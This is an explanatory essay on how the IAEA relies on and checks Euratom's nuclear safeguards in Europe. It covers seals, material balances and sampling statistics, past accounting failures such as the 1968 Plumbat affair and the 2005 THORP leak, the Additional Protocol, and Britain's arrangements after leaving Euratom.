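A seal is a device that shows whether anyone has opened a container. Simple seals have unique markings that inspectors can check, while others send light through a fibre-optic loop and record each opening and closing. The IAEA can rely on a seal that a Euratom inspector attached, provided that it can identify the seal and examine the seal, its wire or cable, and the container. Inspectors have to examine the container because someone could open a box with a removable back without breaking the seal.

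The IAEA also has to know what was in the box when it was sealed. An intact seal gives it reason to believe that the contents haven't changed, but the original measurement still needs checking. If Euratom alone measured the four cans last year and wrongly recorded them as full, the seal would not reveal the mistake.

### Evaluating the results in Vienna

After an inspection, a State Evaluation Group of the IAEA's own staff combines the results with the agency's other information about the country, including evidence gathered outside Euratom. Other committees within the IAEA review the group's findings.

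For plants that handle material in bulk, the IAEA can calculate MUF a second time from its inspectors' measurements. Take the fuel plant whose operator removed 2.0 kg of plutonium and hid it by recording shipments of 50.0 kg when only 48.0 kg had left. The operator's MUF was 0.4 kg. Inspectors who measured the shipments correctly would instead find

MUF = (100.0 + 50.0 − 48.0) − 99.6 = 2.4 kg.

If they had measured as accurately as the operator claimed to, the uncertainty would have been about 0.32 kg, so 2.4 kg would have been far too large to ignore.

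But the IAEA fills any gap in its inspectors' measurements with the operator's figures. If nobody measured the shipments, its version of MUF would also be 0.4 kg. If only a Euratom inspector measured them, the IAEA's result would depend on that inspector. The evaluators therefore have to know who measured each quantity and on which instrument. The accounts already carry a code that records whether a batch was measured in that balance area or elsewhere, and whether staff have remeasured it. The evaluators need a similar record for the inspectors' results.

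The IAEA can also look for patterns across many inspections. It keeps the differences between operators' and inspectors' figures and uses them to estimate how accurate each method is at each plant. The same records could reveal an inspector who had copied the operator's numbers instead of taking measurements, because real measurements vary. If the IAEA's results at a plant typically differed from the operator's by 1 per cent, and Euratom's results from the same kind of counter differed by only 0.1 per cent, the IAEA should ask why.

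Small disagreements will be common even if everyone is honest. The IAEA generally accepts a false alarm probability of around 1 per cent in its statistical tests. If it applied that rate to each can separately, 106 checks at an honest store would produce at least one apparent shortfall about two-thirds of the time. Somebody has to decide whether each shortfall is a real problem, and an inspector who has worked with a partner for years may find it easier to accept the partner's explanation.

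The IAEA needs to decide for itself whether it can draw a conclusion. Its glossary lists an unresolved question, or a failure to meet a safeguards objective for any reason, among possible anomalies that may prevent it from doing so. It can therefore keep a question open after Euratom has closed it.

### Why the IAEA audits the books

The IAEA could avoid relying on Euratom's accounts by keeping its own, but in 1995 it dismissed separate records as costly, intrusive and of little benefit. According to the introduction to the IAEA's report of that year, cost and intrusion matter because states want credible assurances but also want to avoid excessive expense and cumbersome procedures, and to protect their commercial secrets.

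Copying Euratom's figures into another ledger would take little effort but would give the IAEA no new information. To keep independent books, its staff would have to measure material whenever it entered or left a balance area, which at a busy plant would mean being there all the time.

An auditor tests a sample of the entries instead. In the store of 200 cans, this saves less than half the measurements, since the inspectors must check 106. The savings are much larger when the material is in small portions. If the same 400 kg were in 4,000 cans of 0.1 kg, a thief would have to empty 80 of them to obtain 8 kg. By the formula, inspectors would then need only 148 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection, compared with 4,000 measurements for a complete set of books.

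The IAEA also compares the accounts with each other. It matches reported shipments against reported receipts and queries any unmatched amount above about 0.002 of a significant quantity, or 16 g for plutonium. Euratom supplies both reports when material moves between two of the 26 states. When material enters or leaves the Union, the other country supplies one of them.

The audit argument is sound for the books, because a physical check can expose a false entry no matter who wrote it. It does not show that the IAEA can leave the physical checks to Euratom. In the store, increasing the number of checks the IAEA can vouch for from 30 to 106 doubles its chance of finding the theft. Extra checks of this kind add a great deal to effectiveness, even though a second ledger would not.

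### Can two inspectorates share the same blind spot?

Even if every measurement is accurate and authentic, the IAEA and Euratom may both have looked in the wrong place. Under the Protocol, Euratom proposes inspection methods for each plant, and the two bodies examine the design information together. They agree on the boundaries of the balance areas, where inspectors measure material, and where cameras and seals go. The 1992 arrangement added common approaches, procedures and training.

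This shared work has continued. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, told a 2017 conference in Rome that the two bodies had "for decades applied safeguards jointly in Europe", including through joint team inspections (Maiani, Abousahl and Plastino, 2018, *International Cooperation for Enhancing Nuclear Safety, Security, Safeguards and Non-proliferation*). He did not give dates for the joint teams, so he may have meant mainly the years before 1992. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* (2022) describes a course intended for IAEA and Euratom inspectors, among others, on how the chances of selecting and recognising a defective item affect an inspection. Such training should make both groups more competent, but it also gives them the same idea of what an inspection should look like.

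Suppose a sealed store has an old service hatch behind the shelves, but its approved drawing shows only the door. The IAEA and Euratom agree to put a camera on the door and, if it records nothing suspicious, to remeasure only a few cans. Someone takes four cans out through the hatch and leaves dummies in their place. The recordings are genuine, and Euratom reviews them carefully in Luxembourg but finds nothing. A second review by the IAEA in Vienna would find nothing either.

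There are some protections against this. The IAEA applies its own criteria, and its inspectors work in many countries and see different plants and ways of hiding things. Its committees in Vienna can question a plan that the on-site team has taken for granted. Random measurements of the cans do not depend on the drawing, so they could find the dummies even if nobody knew about the hatch.

The objection is still harder to answer than the one about shared errors. A few measurements on a different instrument can expose a bad calibration, but inspectors have no equivalent test for an assumption that nobody has thought to question. The best protection in the 1973 agreement is the IAEA's right to send inspectors to verify a plant's design, in cooperation with Euratom, and to repeat the visit throughout the plant's life. An inspector who had never worked at the store would have a fair chance of noticing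 the hatch while walking round with the drawing.

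## Has Euratom's accounting failed before?

Euratom's accounting has failed mainly by being slow. Accounts kept under its rules revealed the loss of a shipload of uranium in 1968 and a leak of dissolved plutonium in 2005, one two months late and the other about eight. In 1987 and 1988 a scandal over waste drums containing plutonium raised doubts about how well operators recorded their waste. No state under the 1973 agreement is known to have taken declared material for weapons.

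### The uranium that never reached Italy

On 17 November 1968 the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa with 560 drums of yellowcake, a crude uranium concentrate. Fifteen days later it docked at Iskenderun in Turkey without them. TIME's *Uranium* put the cargo at 200 tons of uranium, which would contain about 1,400 kg of uranium-235, or nearly 19 significant quantities. An MP who asked the British government about the loss in July 1977 described it as 200 tons of uranium oxide (Hansard 1977). If 200 tons was the weight of the oxide, the uranium in it weighed about 15 per cent less.

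The drums were bound for SAICA, an Italian paint company. Two months after the ship sailed, Euratom made a routine check with SAICA and learned that the uranium had not arrived. Euratom opened an inquiry into what it called the "Plumbat Affair", but it had no police powers, and TIME described the investigation as "frustratingly incomplete".

Comparing the two ends of a shipment therefore worked. The IAEA estimates that a state would need three to twelve months to turn natural uranium into weapon parts, so two months was fairly quick. Today's monthly reports might not be much faster, because a plant expecting a delivery in early December has until 15 January to send its report for that month. But the ship had reached Turkey more than six weeks before Euratom asked its question, and nobody recovered the uranium.

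Journalists blamed Israel, which denied responsibility. According to Insight's *The secrets of Israel's Bomb coup*, a newspaper article published alongside a 1978 book on the affair, the European Commission kept the loss secret for nine years out of embarrassment.

The IAEA had no part in Euratom's safeguards in 1968. Even if the 1973 agreement had been in force, it might not have helped much, because yellowcake is usually too impure to fall under the IAEA's full accounting requirements. According to Ozga, Euratom's reporting began earlier in the fuel cycle, with mining and the extraction of ore. In this case Euratom, the regional body, had accounts that the IAEA would probably have lacked.

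### Plutonium in the waste drums

Transnuklear, a German company, transported nuclear fuel in West Germany until the government suspended its licences. Science for Peace's *A Nuclear Watergate* describes an embezzlement scandal centred on the discovery of high-level waste, including plutonium, in several thousand drums. Some of the trail led to the nuclear research centre at Mol in Belgium. In February 1988 two Belgian MPs, Winkel and Geysels, proposed a parliamentary inquiry in *Voorstel tot oprichting van een commissie belast met het onderzoek*. They considered it established that unidentified drums of unknown origin stood inside the centre's fence, that drums contaminated with plutonium had entered Belgium without a licence, and that nobody could consult reliable accounts. Because they wanted an inquiry, they had reason to stress the failures.

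Euratom and the IAEA investigated after the allegations became public. In Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards*, British minister David Mellor reported that officials from the two bodies had carried out "exhaustive checks" and had found no breach of safeguards and no evidence that anyone had diverted nuclear material "of significance". Another minister, Lynda Chalker, said in a separate Hansard answer that the joint inspection had produced no evidence of any failure of Euratom safeguards.

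The Commission's own investigation, however, found management failures at the Mol plant in accounting for and monitoring radioactive waste, Mellor said in a June 1988 answer recorded in Hansard (1988).

Safeguards can be intact while waste records are poor. Under Article 11 of the 1973 agreement, safeguards end on material that is too diluted to be useful or that nobody could practicably recover, so some waste is removed from the accounts. That is sensible for gloves and rags with traces of plutonium on them, but it means inspectors can be right that nothing significant is missing and still know little about what is in a given drum.

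The public statements give no date for when the mislabelling began, so it is unclear how long it went unnoticed. The IAEA investigated jointly with Euratom, whose own safeguards were in question. A 15-member European Parliament committee also investigated and reported in July 1988. Its remit, set out in Hansard's *Nuclear Materials*, covered the Commission's safeguards duties and the plutonium in the barrels. When an MP asked the British government to pay for an independent evaluation of safeguards in the Community, Chalker answered "No" without elaborating.

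During the same months Wilhelm Gmelin, Euratom's safeguards director, told a West German parliamentary inquiry about three violations of the rule that operators must use material for its declared purpose. An MP mentioned the violations in a parliamentary question without describing them (Hansard, 1988), and Mellor replied only that none involved material in Britain. They may have been unrelated to Transnuklear, but they show that Euratom sometimes caught operators breaking this rule, which the IAEA does not enforce.

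### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, dissolved spent reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover its uranium and plutonium. On 20 April 2005 the operator discovered that a pipe had broken inside a heavily shielded cell. The leak had begun before 28 August 2004. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, about 83 cubic metres of solution had leaked onto the floor. It contained some 22 tonnes of fuel, including around 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities.

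The pipe broke just above an accountancy tank, where the operator measured the incoming liquor. The missing plutonium therefore showed up as a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between how much the spent fuel should have contained and how much the plant measured.

According to a US Department of Energy account, the difference was slightly outside its normal range in July and August 2004, but safeguards staff were not concerned. In March 2005 there was a significant discrepancy in the material balance. Operators also failed to respond properly to uranium in samples from the cell's sump and to erratic readings of the liquid level there. The level gauge had stuck, and when staff reset it remotely, its reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, with no working gauge, the shipper/receiver calculation alerted the company, "albeit rather slowly".

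The first deviation is easier to excuse than the later ones. The leak grew much faster after January 2005, when the pipe finally broke through, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. A small steady loss is hard to see in any one month. Suppose that each month's loss equals one standard uncertainty in that month's balance. After n months the total loss is n units, but independent random errors grow only as √n, so the loss stands out by a factor of

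n / √n = √n.

One month's figures would not prove a loss, but nine months' figures together would put it at three standard uncertainties. But by the spring of 2005 the company had stronger evidence than a faint trend. The Independent (2005) reported that the company had admitted, in its own inquiry, that staff missed opportunities to find the leak between January and 19 April.

Nobody stole the plutonium at THORP, and the liquor was so radioactive that stealing it would have been very difficult. But the accounting was too slow. The leak lasted about eight months, and the IAEA estimates that turning plutonium in irradiated fuel into weapon parts takes one to three months.

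Euratom was better equipped to check this site than most. By 2006, the European Commission's research centre had run an analytical laboratory at Sellafield for about six years so that inspectors could check the flow of material independently of the operator, according to *Voorbeelden van de blijvende samenwerking tussen de Europese Commissie*, a note on its joint projects with the IAEA. Yet the published accounts of the leak credit the operator's calculations with revealing it, and none mentions a warning from Euratom.

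In February 2006, ten months after the discovery, the European Commission formally warned the operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, about its accounting and reporting across the site, including THORP. *Decision 2006/626* (2006) did not find that material had been lost or diverted. It required the company to fix the failures within a set period and show by a later deadline that the fixes had worked. A Commission spokesman was blunter in The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*, saying that inspectors had been unable to do their work properly, that the company had changed technical characteristics of the plant without telling the Commission, and that the Commission could not be sure what was happening to the material at any given time.

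The leak is often mentioned alongside a separate Sellafield figure, the nearly 30 kg of plutonium that was unaccounted for in February 2005. The environmental news site edie reported that this gap did not directly prompt the warning. At a plant handling 5,000 kg a year, measurement uncertainty alone could come to about 14 kg. A 30 kg gap would be roughly twice that, which would justify an investigation but not establish a loss.

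The Commission's decision does not mention the IAEA. Britain had nuclear weapons, and the agency could inspect its civil plants only under a voluntary offer, so the THORP case tests Euratom and operators under its rules, but not the 1973 arrangement. In a state without nuclear weapons, the IAEA would have received the shipper/receiver differences in its monthly reports and could have asked about them.

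A much smaller mistake passed through Euratom's own offices. According to CORDIS's *Final report into inadvertent transport of plutonium*, on 2 September 1999 a Commission laboratory in Geel, Belgium, sent off a container holding 0.91 g of plutonium in solution, which travelled to England by way of Euratom's safeguards directorate in Luxembourg. Everyone thought the container was empty. Five weeks later, an engineer at the English company that had made it found the plutonium during a routine radiation check, according to edie's *Plutonium that was accidentally sent to UK given "richter" reading*, which gave the quantity as 0.69 g. The amount was trivial, but the paperwork had not revealed the error.

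### From inspecting material to auditing operators

By the time of the THORP leak, the Commission had already changed what it wanted its inspectors to do. In 2001 it appointed three experts to review the inspectorate, then called the Euratom Safeguards Office. They included Bruno Pellaud, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1993 to 1999. The group began work that June and delivered the European Commission's *Review of the Euratom Safeguards Office by a High Level Expert Group* (2002) the following February.

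According to a summary of the review on the legal database vLex, the group thought the office should "first and foremost" ensure that everyone who handles nuclear material keeps correct accounts and has effective monitoring systems. The office should also cooperate openly with the IAEA and ensure that nobody diverts material. One of the group's twelve recommendations was that the office should base its objectives on Community rules and not on other verification regimes. In June 2002 the Commission adopted a new mission statement and merged the office into its energy and transport department, where a new directorate took over nuclear inspection, according to the European Parliament's *Office du contrôle de sécurité d'Euratom OCSE* (2003).

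The new emphasis fitted Euratom's legal powers, which apply directly to operators. An operator with good scales, trained staff and honest books is easier to check later. In February 2009 the Commission published criteria for a good accounting system, several of which went beyond what its regulation required. ESARDA (2010), the bulletin of a European association for safeguards research, describes what auditors would look for. A member of management should assure the chief executive in writing every year that the whole system is fit for purpose. Staff should be suitably trained, and information about anomalies should reach the person in charge of the accounts. Auditors would read organisation charts and training records, and interview staff.

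An audit like this might have done more good at THORP than another set of measurements. The plant's figures had shown a discrepancy, but the people who saw it acted too slowly. An auditor who asked in 2004 what happened when a balance fell outside its limits might have exposed this weakness.

For an IAEA that uses Euratom's measurements, the gain is less clear. In the store of 200 cans where a thief had emptied four, the IAEA's 30 measurements and Euratom's 76 together gave a 95 per cent chance of detection. If Euratom replaced half its measurements with an audit of the operator's procedures, the two bodies would check 68 cans between them, and the chance would fall to

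1 − (132 × 131 × 130 × 129) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.81.

Auditors might praise the store's records, which would be in perfect order because the thief had not touched them. To return to 95 per cent, the IAEA would have to measure the missing cans itself.

Under the 1973 agreement, a large shift from measuring to auditing would release the IAEA from the agreed limit on its inspections. But the agency would need to notice the shift and find the staff for more inspections. The recommendation to base objectives on Community rules makes this harder, since an inspection can satisfy Euratom's rules without meeting the IAEA's criteria.

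From early 2009 to May 2010, a working group of ESARDA, the European safeguards research association, analysed the legal basis for the IAEA to take part in Euratom's audits and what the IAEA might gain. The group could not agree unanimously on its final report about how to conduct audits, and it asked the Commission to explain its audit doctrine. ESARDA's members included Sellafield Ltd, EDF and Areva, operators whose systems Euratom might audit. They gave useful advice on what was practical, but they also had an interest in light audits.

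### The case for Euratom

None of this makes Euratom a weak inspectorate. Its inspectors come from several countries, and its member states have had reason to watch each other, which makes it hard for one government to arrange a cover-up. Ozga notes that the IAEA has to negotiate the detailed safeguards rules for each plant, while Euratom imposes its own. Euratom can also take a reluctant operator to the European Court of Justice. Its rules had no exemption for small quantities in peaceful use, so the three grams of plutonium that the IAEA might have exempted in Iraq would not have been exempt in Europe.

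These powers took time to work. Ozga writes that in Euratom's first years some companies filed late or incomplete reports and others filed none. France kept inspectors out of the plants in its military programme, but this matters less for the 1973 agreement, which does not cover France.

Euratom also has many measurements from decades of inspections, which it can use to learn how accurate each plant's methods normally are and to recognise results that look wrong. A new inspectorate would need years to build the same record.

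Euratom's annual results were mostly good. According to the European Parliament's *Euratom Safeguards Office*, Euratom's report on 1999 and 2000 found that material unaccounted for was acceptable at "nearly all" installations, and Euratom was still investigating some small discrepancies with operators. Euratom again found no diversion in its 2001 report, though it was still resolving some differences between operators' and inspectors' evaluations. The IAEA also found no evidence of diversion or misuse in the EU in 2000, but it listed areas for improvement in technical matters and verification procedures, according to a later European Parliament summary. A minister told the British Parliament that the Commission had reported no evidence of diversion for 2002 (Hansard, 2004).

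The IAEA's agreement is some evidence, since the agency had its own inspectors at the plants and was willing to criticise. But it is weaker evidence than two separate conclusions would be, because the agency relied partly on Euratom's data.

### What a clean record can prove

How far "no diversion found" should reassure anyone depends on how likely the inspectors were to find one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before looking at the evidence an outside government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has diverted material in a given country. If inspectors would have caught a diversion nine times out of ten and found nothing, the chance falls to

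(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 per cent. If they would have caught it only one time in five, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. For an undeclared plant that no inspector visits, accounts that balance leave the estimate at 10 per cent, as Iraq's declared fuel did.

Euratom's long record is therefore good evidence about large thefts of declared material from plants that its inspectors measured regularly. It is weak evidence about small, slow losses at big plants, where uncertainty in the material balance can hide several kilograms. The record also doesn't show whether good inspection or good behaviour kept it clean, because a much worse inspectorate would have had the same record if no European government or operator wanted to divert material.

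Errors are more informative because they test the system regardless of anyone's intent. A ship that failed to arrive and a pipe that leaked both caused real gaps in the accounts, and the accounts revealed them. These are only two cases, and in neither had a thief falsified the books to hide the loss. They suggest that Euratom's accounts will eventually reveal a large loss, but not that they will do so in time or reveal a loss that an insider has disguised.

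The record is also limited to what the Commission has disclosed. An outsider counting known losses in 1975 would have missed the 200 tons of uranium because the Commission had not yet disclosed that loss.

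## What does the IAEA learn without Euratom?

Euratom's accounts cover nuclear material that an operator has reported. To look for anything else in the European Union, the IAEA relies on government statements, dust its inspectors wipe off surfaces, satellite images, trade records and published information. Most of this reaches the IAEA without Euratom's help, but the European Commission still collects the declarations that concern nuclear material, including some that the post-Iraq reforms introduced.

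### Who declares what

The Additional Protocol, which grew out of Programme 93+2, is the legal basis for much of the new information. The Board approved the model text in May 1997. The version for Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members took effect only on 30 April 2004, after thirteen governments and the Community had completed their own procedures.

An ordinary safeguards agreement covers nuclear material and the plants that hold it. The Additional Protocol also covers activities that a country might start before it has any material to hide, such as research or making centrifuge parts. Article 2 of the European text divides the reporting like this:

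| Subject of the declaration | Who sends it to the IAEA |
|---|---|
| Fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material | The state |
| Manufacture of key equipment, such as centrifuge parts | The state |
| Exports of listed equipment | The state |
| Plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | The state |
| Uranium mines and concentration plants | The Commission |
| Large stocks of uranium too impure for full accounting | The Commission |
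| Material exempted from safeguards | The Commission |
| Buildings on each nuclear site | The state and the Commission |
| Certain waste on which safeguards have ended | The state and the Commission |

The split roughly follows Euratom's powers, which concern nuclear material. A workshop that makes rotor tubes for centrifuges may never handle uranium, so Euratom has no accounts for it and the government reports it to the IAEA. A government may also hand its share of the reporting to the Commission by letter. Some have done so, and nearly all their declarations still go through the Commission.

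The table's sixth row covers yellowcake, to which the full accounting rules largely don't apply. The reporting threshold is ten tonnes of uranium at one location, so a stock as large as the cargo that vanished from the *Scheersberg A* in 1968 would now appear in a declaration to the IAEA.

Site descriptions show how the two channels overlap. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, each government designates a representative for every nuclear site. The representative sends the Commission a description of the buildings and updates it by 1 April each year. Operators are responsible for making the description correct and complete, except for buildings without nuclear material, which are the government's responsibility. The site can include closed-down plants and hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle irradiated material by remote control. Before 1991 the IAEA had no right to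 such a description of Tuwaitha, where its inspectors saw little more than a quarter of the site.

A government with a secret plant would leave it out of these declarations too. The declarations are useful because the IAEA can compare them with other evidence, and because a false one is a breach even if inspectors find no uranium.

### Access to undeclared places

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors a right called complementary access. On a nuclear site, they can ask to see any building on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They don't need to suspect anything, but they must choose buildings selectively rather than work through the site systematically. At a declared workshop elsewhere in the country, they need a question or inconsistency to resolve, and the government normally gets a chance to answer before they visit.

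The IAEA can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location in the country. If the government cannot provide access there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request another way, such as by offering access to neighbouring locations.

The IAEA notifies both the government and the Community when a visit to a site involves nuclear material, but only the government when it wants to see a workshop that has none. Euratom inspectors may come along where appropriate, as long as they cause no delay.

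With these rights, the IAEA could have asked to see the Tuwaitha buildings where Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment. Tarmiya would have been harder because it was not a declared nuclear site, so the agency would first have needed a reason to pick it out from Iraq's other factories. Iraq could also have refused entry, as North Korea did in 1993, and the IAEA would again have had to take the matter to its Board and the Security Council.

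### What inspectors can learn from dust

An inspector takes an environmental sample by rubbing a small cotton cloth over equipment, ledges or floors. Work with uranium releases particles too small to see, and cleaning rarely removes all of them.

A single particle can be enough to tell natural uranium from reactor fuel, or reactor fuel from weapons material. A sphere of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, about 0.72 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, so the particle would hold more than 90 million of them. If a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by weight, registered one in a hundred of these, it would count about 900,000. The random error in such a count is roughly its square root, or about 0.1 per cent here, which is easily small enough to distinguish these materials.

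Laboratories measure particles one at a time because an average can hide the one that matters. If a cloth picked up 10,000 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 90 per cent, the average enrichment would be

(10,000 × 0.72 + 90) / 10,001 ≈ 0.73 per cent.

An analyst who dissolved the whole sample could easily mistake it for natural uranium, but measuring the odd particle separately would provide evidence of enrichment to weapons grade.

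The evidence still needs interpreting, because particles travel on second-hand equipment. In 2003, IAEA inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles on Iranian centrifuge equipment, and Iran blamed parts it had bought abroad. The agency compared the particles with those from centrifuge components that Pakistan supplied. After about two years, it concluded that the foreign parts probably explained most of the particles.

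One of the laboratories that analyse the IAEA's samples belongs to the Commission's research centre in Karlsruhe. But the samples carry codes instead of place names, and the IAEA can also send part of a sample to a laboratory outside the EU.

### Pictures, trade and published information

Commercial satellite images can show a new building, a heavy power line or trucks leaving a site. At Tarmiya, inspectors on the ground noticed a clue in the electricity supply. Images help less when a plant occupies an ordinary building in a city, as Iraq's diffusion group did in Rashdiya, unless somebody already knows which building to watch.

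Governments report their exports of listed equipment every quarter, and an importing government must confirm a delivery if the IAEA asks. Suppose a European firm could make 10,000 rotor tubes a year. Declared enrichment plants bought 7,000, and importers elsewhere confirmed another 2,000. The IAEA might not know whether the other 1,000 were rejected, unsold or never made, because the Protocol requires only a description of the scale of the work, not a record of each tube. This gap is much weaker evidence than MUF, but it raises a specific question, which is enough for the IAEA to request access to the workshop.

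The agency also reads scientific papers, company publications and news reports. Some companies voluntarily tell it about suspicious requests to buy their equipment. Governments can pass on intelligence, which gave inspectors some of their best leads in Iraq. But a government may be wrong or may have its own reasons for accusing a rival. The IAEA usually cannot see how the government obtained the information.

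### The broader conclusion

The State Evaluation Group for each country compares all this with the declared accounts and inspection results. Each year the IAEA decides whether it can draw the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. It can do so only if it has found no sign that anyone diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It draws the conclusion separately for each state, so there is none for Euratom as a whole.

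An outside government that had put the chance of a secret plant at 10 per cent would lower its estimate to about 5 per cent if the IAEA's wider search had a 50 per cent chance of finding such a plant and found nothing. If the search had an 80 per cent chance, the estimate would fall to about 2 per cent. The IAEA does not publish a figure for its chance of finding a secret plant. Blix told the Board during the Programme 93+2 debates that no system could give absolute assurance.

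The number of countries with the broader conclusion has barely moved in recent years:

| Year | Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol in force | Broader conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 136 | 74 |
| 2024 | 137 | 75 |
| 2025 | 138 | 75 |

The figures for 2023 come from Nuclear Engineering International and those for 2024 from the IAEA. The EU (2026) gave the figure of 75 in a statement on the agency's report for 2025, and said that the IAEA was still evaluating the other 63. The total was already 74 in 2022. It did not rise in 2023, although Lesotho received the conclusion for the first time that year, so at least one other country must have dropped out of the total.

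The IAEA can be unable to draw the conclusion for reasons outside a country's control. The EU told the Board that this happened again with Ukraine in 2025, because inspectors could not reach some of its declared material. The IAEA still concluded that the declared material it could cover had stayed in peaceful use, and found no sign of a proliferation concern.

The agency has no basis for any conclusion about some other countries. At the end of June 2025, 13 countries with little or no nuclear material still had an old form of protocol that suspends their duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify. The agency no longer draws conclusions about them, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

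All 26 EU states without nuclear weapons have the Additional Protocol in force. All or nearly all of them are on the IAEA's list, where they make up about a third of the 75 states. Lithuania has received the conclusion every year since 2003, according to VATESI, its nuclear regulator.

### Fewer visits to reactors

In the 1990s, reformers hoped that the IAEA could inspect declared reactors less often if it was confident that a country had no secret plants. The agency has done this since 2002 under the name "integrated safeguards". Rockwood's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* gives the example of a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium. If the IAEA can assure itself that the country has no undeclared reprocessing, it can cut its inspections from four a year to one.

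Under the 1992 arrangement, the IAEA and Euratom between them made 160 visits a year to 40 such reactors, with one stocktaking and three interim inspections at each. The lighter schedule would require 40 visits. Dividing the work with Euratom halved the IAEA's share of the interim visits, whereas the broader conclusion removes most of the need for them.

The saving depends on how good the search for secret plants is. Suppose that a country wants to take spent fuel from a reactor and extract the plutonium in a secret plant. The IAEA can stop it by detecting either step. With invented numbers, and assuming that the two chances of detection are independent:

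| | Chance of detecting the removal of fuel | Chance of detecting the secret plant | Chance of missing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four visits, little search | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| One visit, good search | 60% | 80% | 8% |
| One visit, poor search | 60% | 30% | 28% |

The broader conclusion lets the IAEA move from the first arrangement to the second. But if the agency overestimates how effective its search is, it ends up with the third arrangement, and its inspectors at the reactor will not notice the difference between the second and third.

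Between 2019 and 2024, the IAEA standardised how it makes this trade-off. For each country, IAEA staff list the routes the government could take to obtain a significant quantity of weapons material and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes two to five years, and long term beyond that. To keep the estimates consistent, experts defined a model secret plant with standard processing times.

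Staff then set a detection goal for each route, with higher goals for short routes and those that use plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. They use these goals to set a target for detecting each step, and choose inspections and other checks to meet the targets. Senior managers review the plan, and the head of the safeguards department approves it.

By June 2025 the IAEA had applied this method to 45 countries, all of which had the broader conclusion. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. The agency had designed the change to fit its existing resources, so the result is weak evidence that the old number of visits was right.

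### The dispute over the State-level concept

Under the State-level concept, the IAEA plans safeguards for a country as a whole, using all the information available. It had been doing this for years when Russia openly challenged the concept in 2012. Russia had supported the reforms after Iraq. As a nuclear-weapon state, it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the IAEA would not have applied the concept to Russia in the same way.

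This account of Russia's position comes from Rockwood, the IAEA lawyer responsible for the legal side of safeguards until November 2013. Writing in 2014, she was defending work that was partly her own. She reports that Russia and some other governments feared political and subjective judgements about states. They wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "safeguards-relevant information" and questioned whether the secretariat could go ahead without approval from the Board or the General Conference.

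The fear of unequal treatment had some basis. Under the concept, two countries can have identical reactors, yet one receives one inspection a year and the other four. The difference reflects what the IAEA has been able to conclude about the rest of each country, and a government that has refused the Additional Protocol could fairly see the extra inspections as a penalty for refusing.

Defenders replied mainly that the standard agreement gives the IAEA a duty to verify completeness. The agreement's drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspection to material that the state had reported. Rockwood also cites decisions from the early 1990s, including resolutions in September 1991 that asked the IAEA to verify that South Africa's inventory was correct and complete. The duty cannot have come from the Additional Protocol, which did not exist then. In her view, the Protocol adds more routine access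 to information and places.

Some critics accepted that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared work but denied that it may look for them. Rockwood calls this disingenuous, since anyone who does not look for such signs is unlikely to find them. Blix made the same point in 1995 with the story of a man who searches for his key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

The defenders have a much stronger case than the critics on completeness. But a duty to look for secret plants does not determine how many inspections each country should receive, or who should decide. The critics had a stronger point on those questions, because the secretariat explained its method in detail only after the General Conference asked for a report in 2012. A supplementary document followed in 2014, which the General Conference has since welcomed.

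That document listed six factors that may make one country's safeguards differ from another's, including the technical capability of the state or regional accounting system. Euratom's technical capability can therefore affect how the IAEA inspects EU countries, even though the secretariat plans for each country separately.

The standard times and detection goals partly address the charge of subjectivity. The IAEA says its method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". But its staff set the targets under internal instructions, so an outside government cannot easily check whether they treated a friend and a rival alike.

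The list of contributors raises a related doubt, because experts from the European Commission helped develop the method the IAEA uses to plan its inspections in the EU. Experts from thirteen countries also contributed, including eight EU members and Russia. Someone has to supply the technical knowledge, and Russia's participation makes a purely Western bias less likely. However, Brazil was the only developing country on the list.

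### Cooperation in 2025 and 2026

Recent official statements describe Euratom as supporting the IAEA as much as being checked by it. The EU told the Board in June 2026 that it backs integrated safeguards and the State-level concept. It listed technical support programmes run by the Commission and member states, and said the Commission and eight EU countries are partners in COMPASS, an IAEA scheme that helps countries build up their nuclear accounting. Euratom (2025) told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2025 that it was continuing to help Ukraine with safeguards and nuclear safety and security.

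These statements are diplomatic, and the EU's statement does not count shared inspections or disagreements between inspectors. The EU also has an interest in a system in which the broader conclusion leads to fewer visits. The 2025 regulation is stronger evidence of current practice, because it requires the site representatives to send the Commission their descriptions every year.

### Britain without Euratom

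Britain left Euratom in January 2020, but Euratom's inspectors continued their work until the transition period ended that December. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already licensed Britain's nuclear sites, then took over the accounts and inspections. Two new agreements between Britain and the IAEA, a voluntary offer and an Additional Protocol, took effect at the same time and replaced the ones that had included Euratom.

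The IAEA's rights changed little when Britain left Euratom. It can still choose which British civil plants to inspect, and it still gets its figures from an official body that collects them from the operators. The withdrawal agreement required Britain to buy Euratom's safeguards equipment in the country, so the cameras and instruments could stay where they were.

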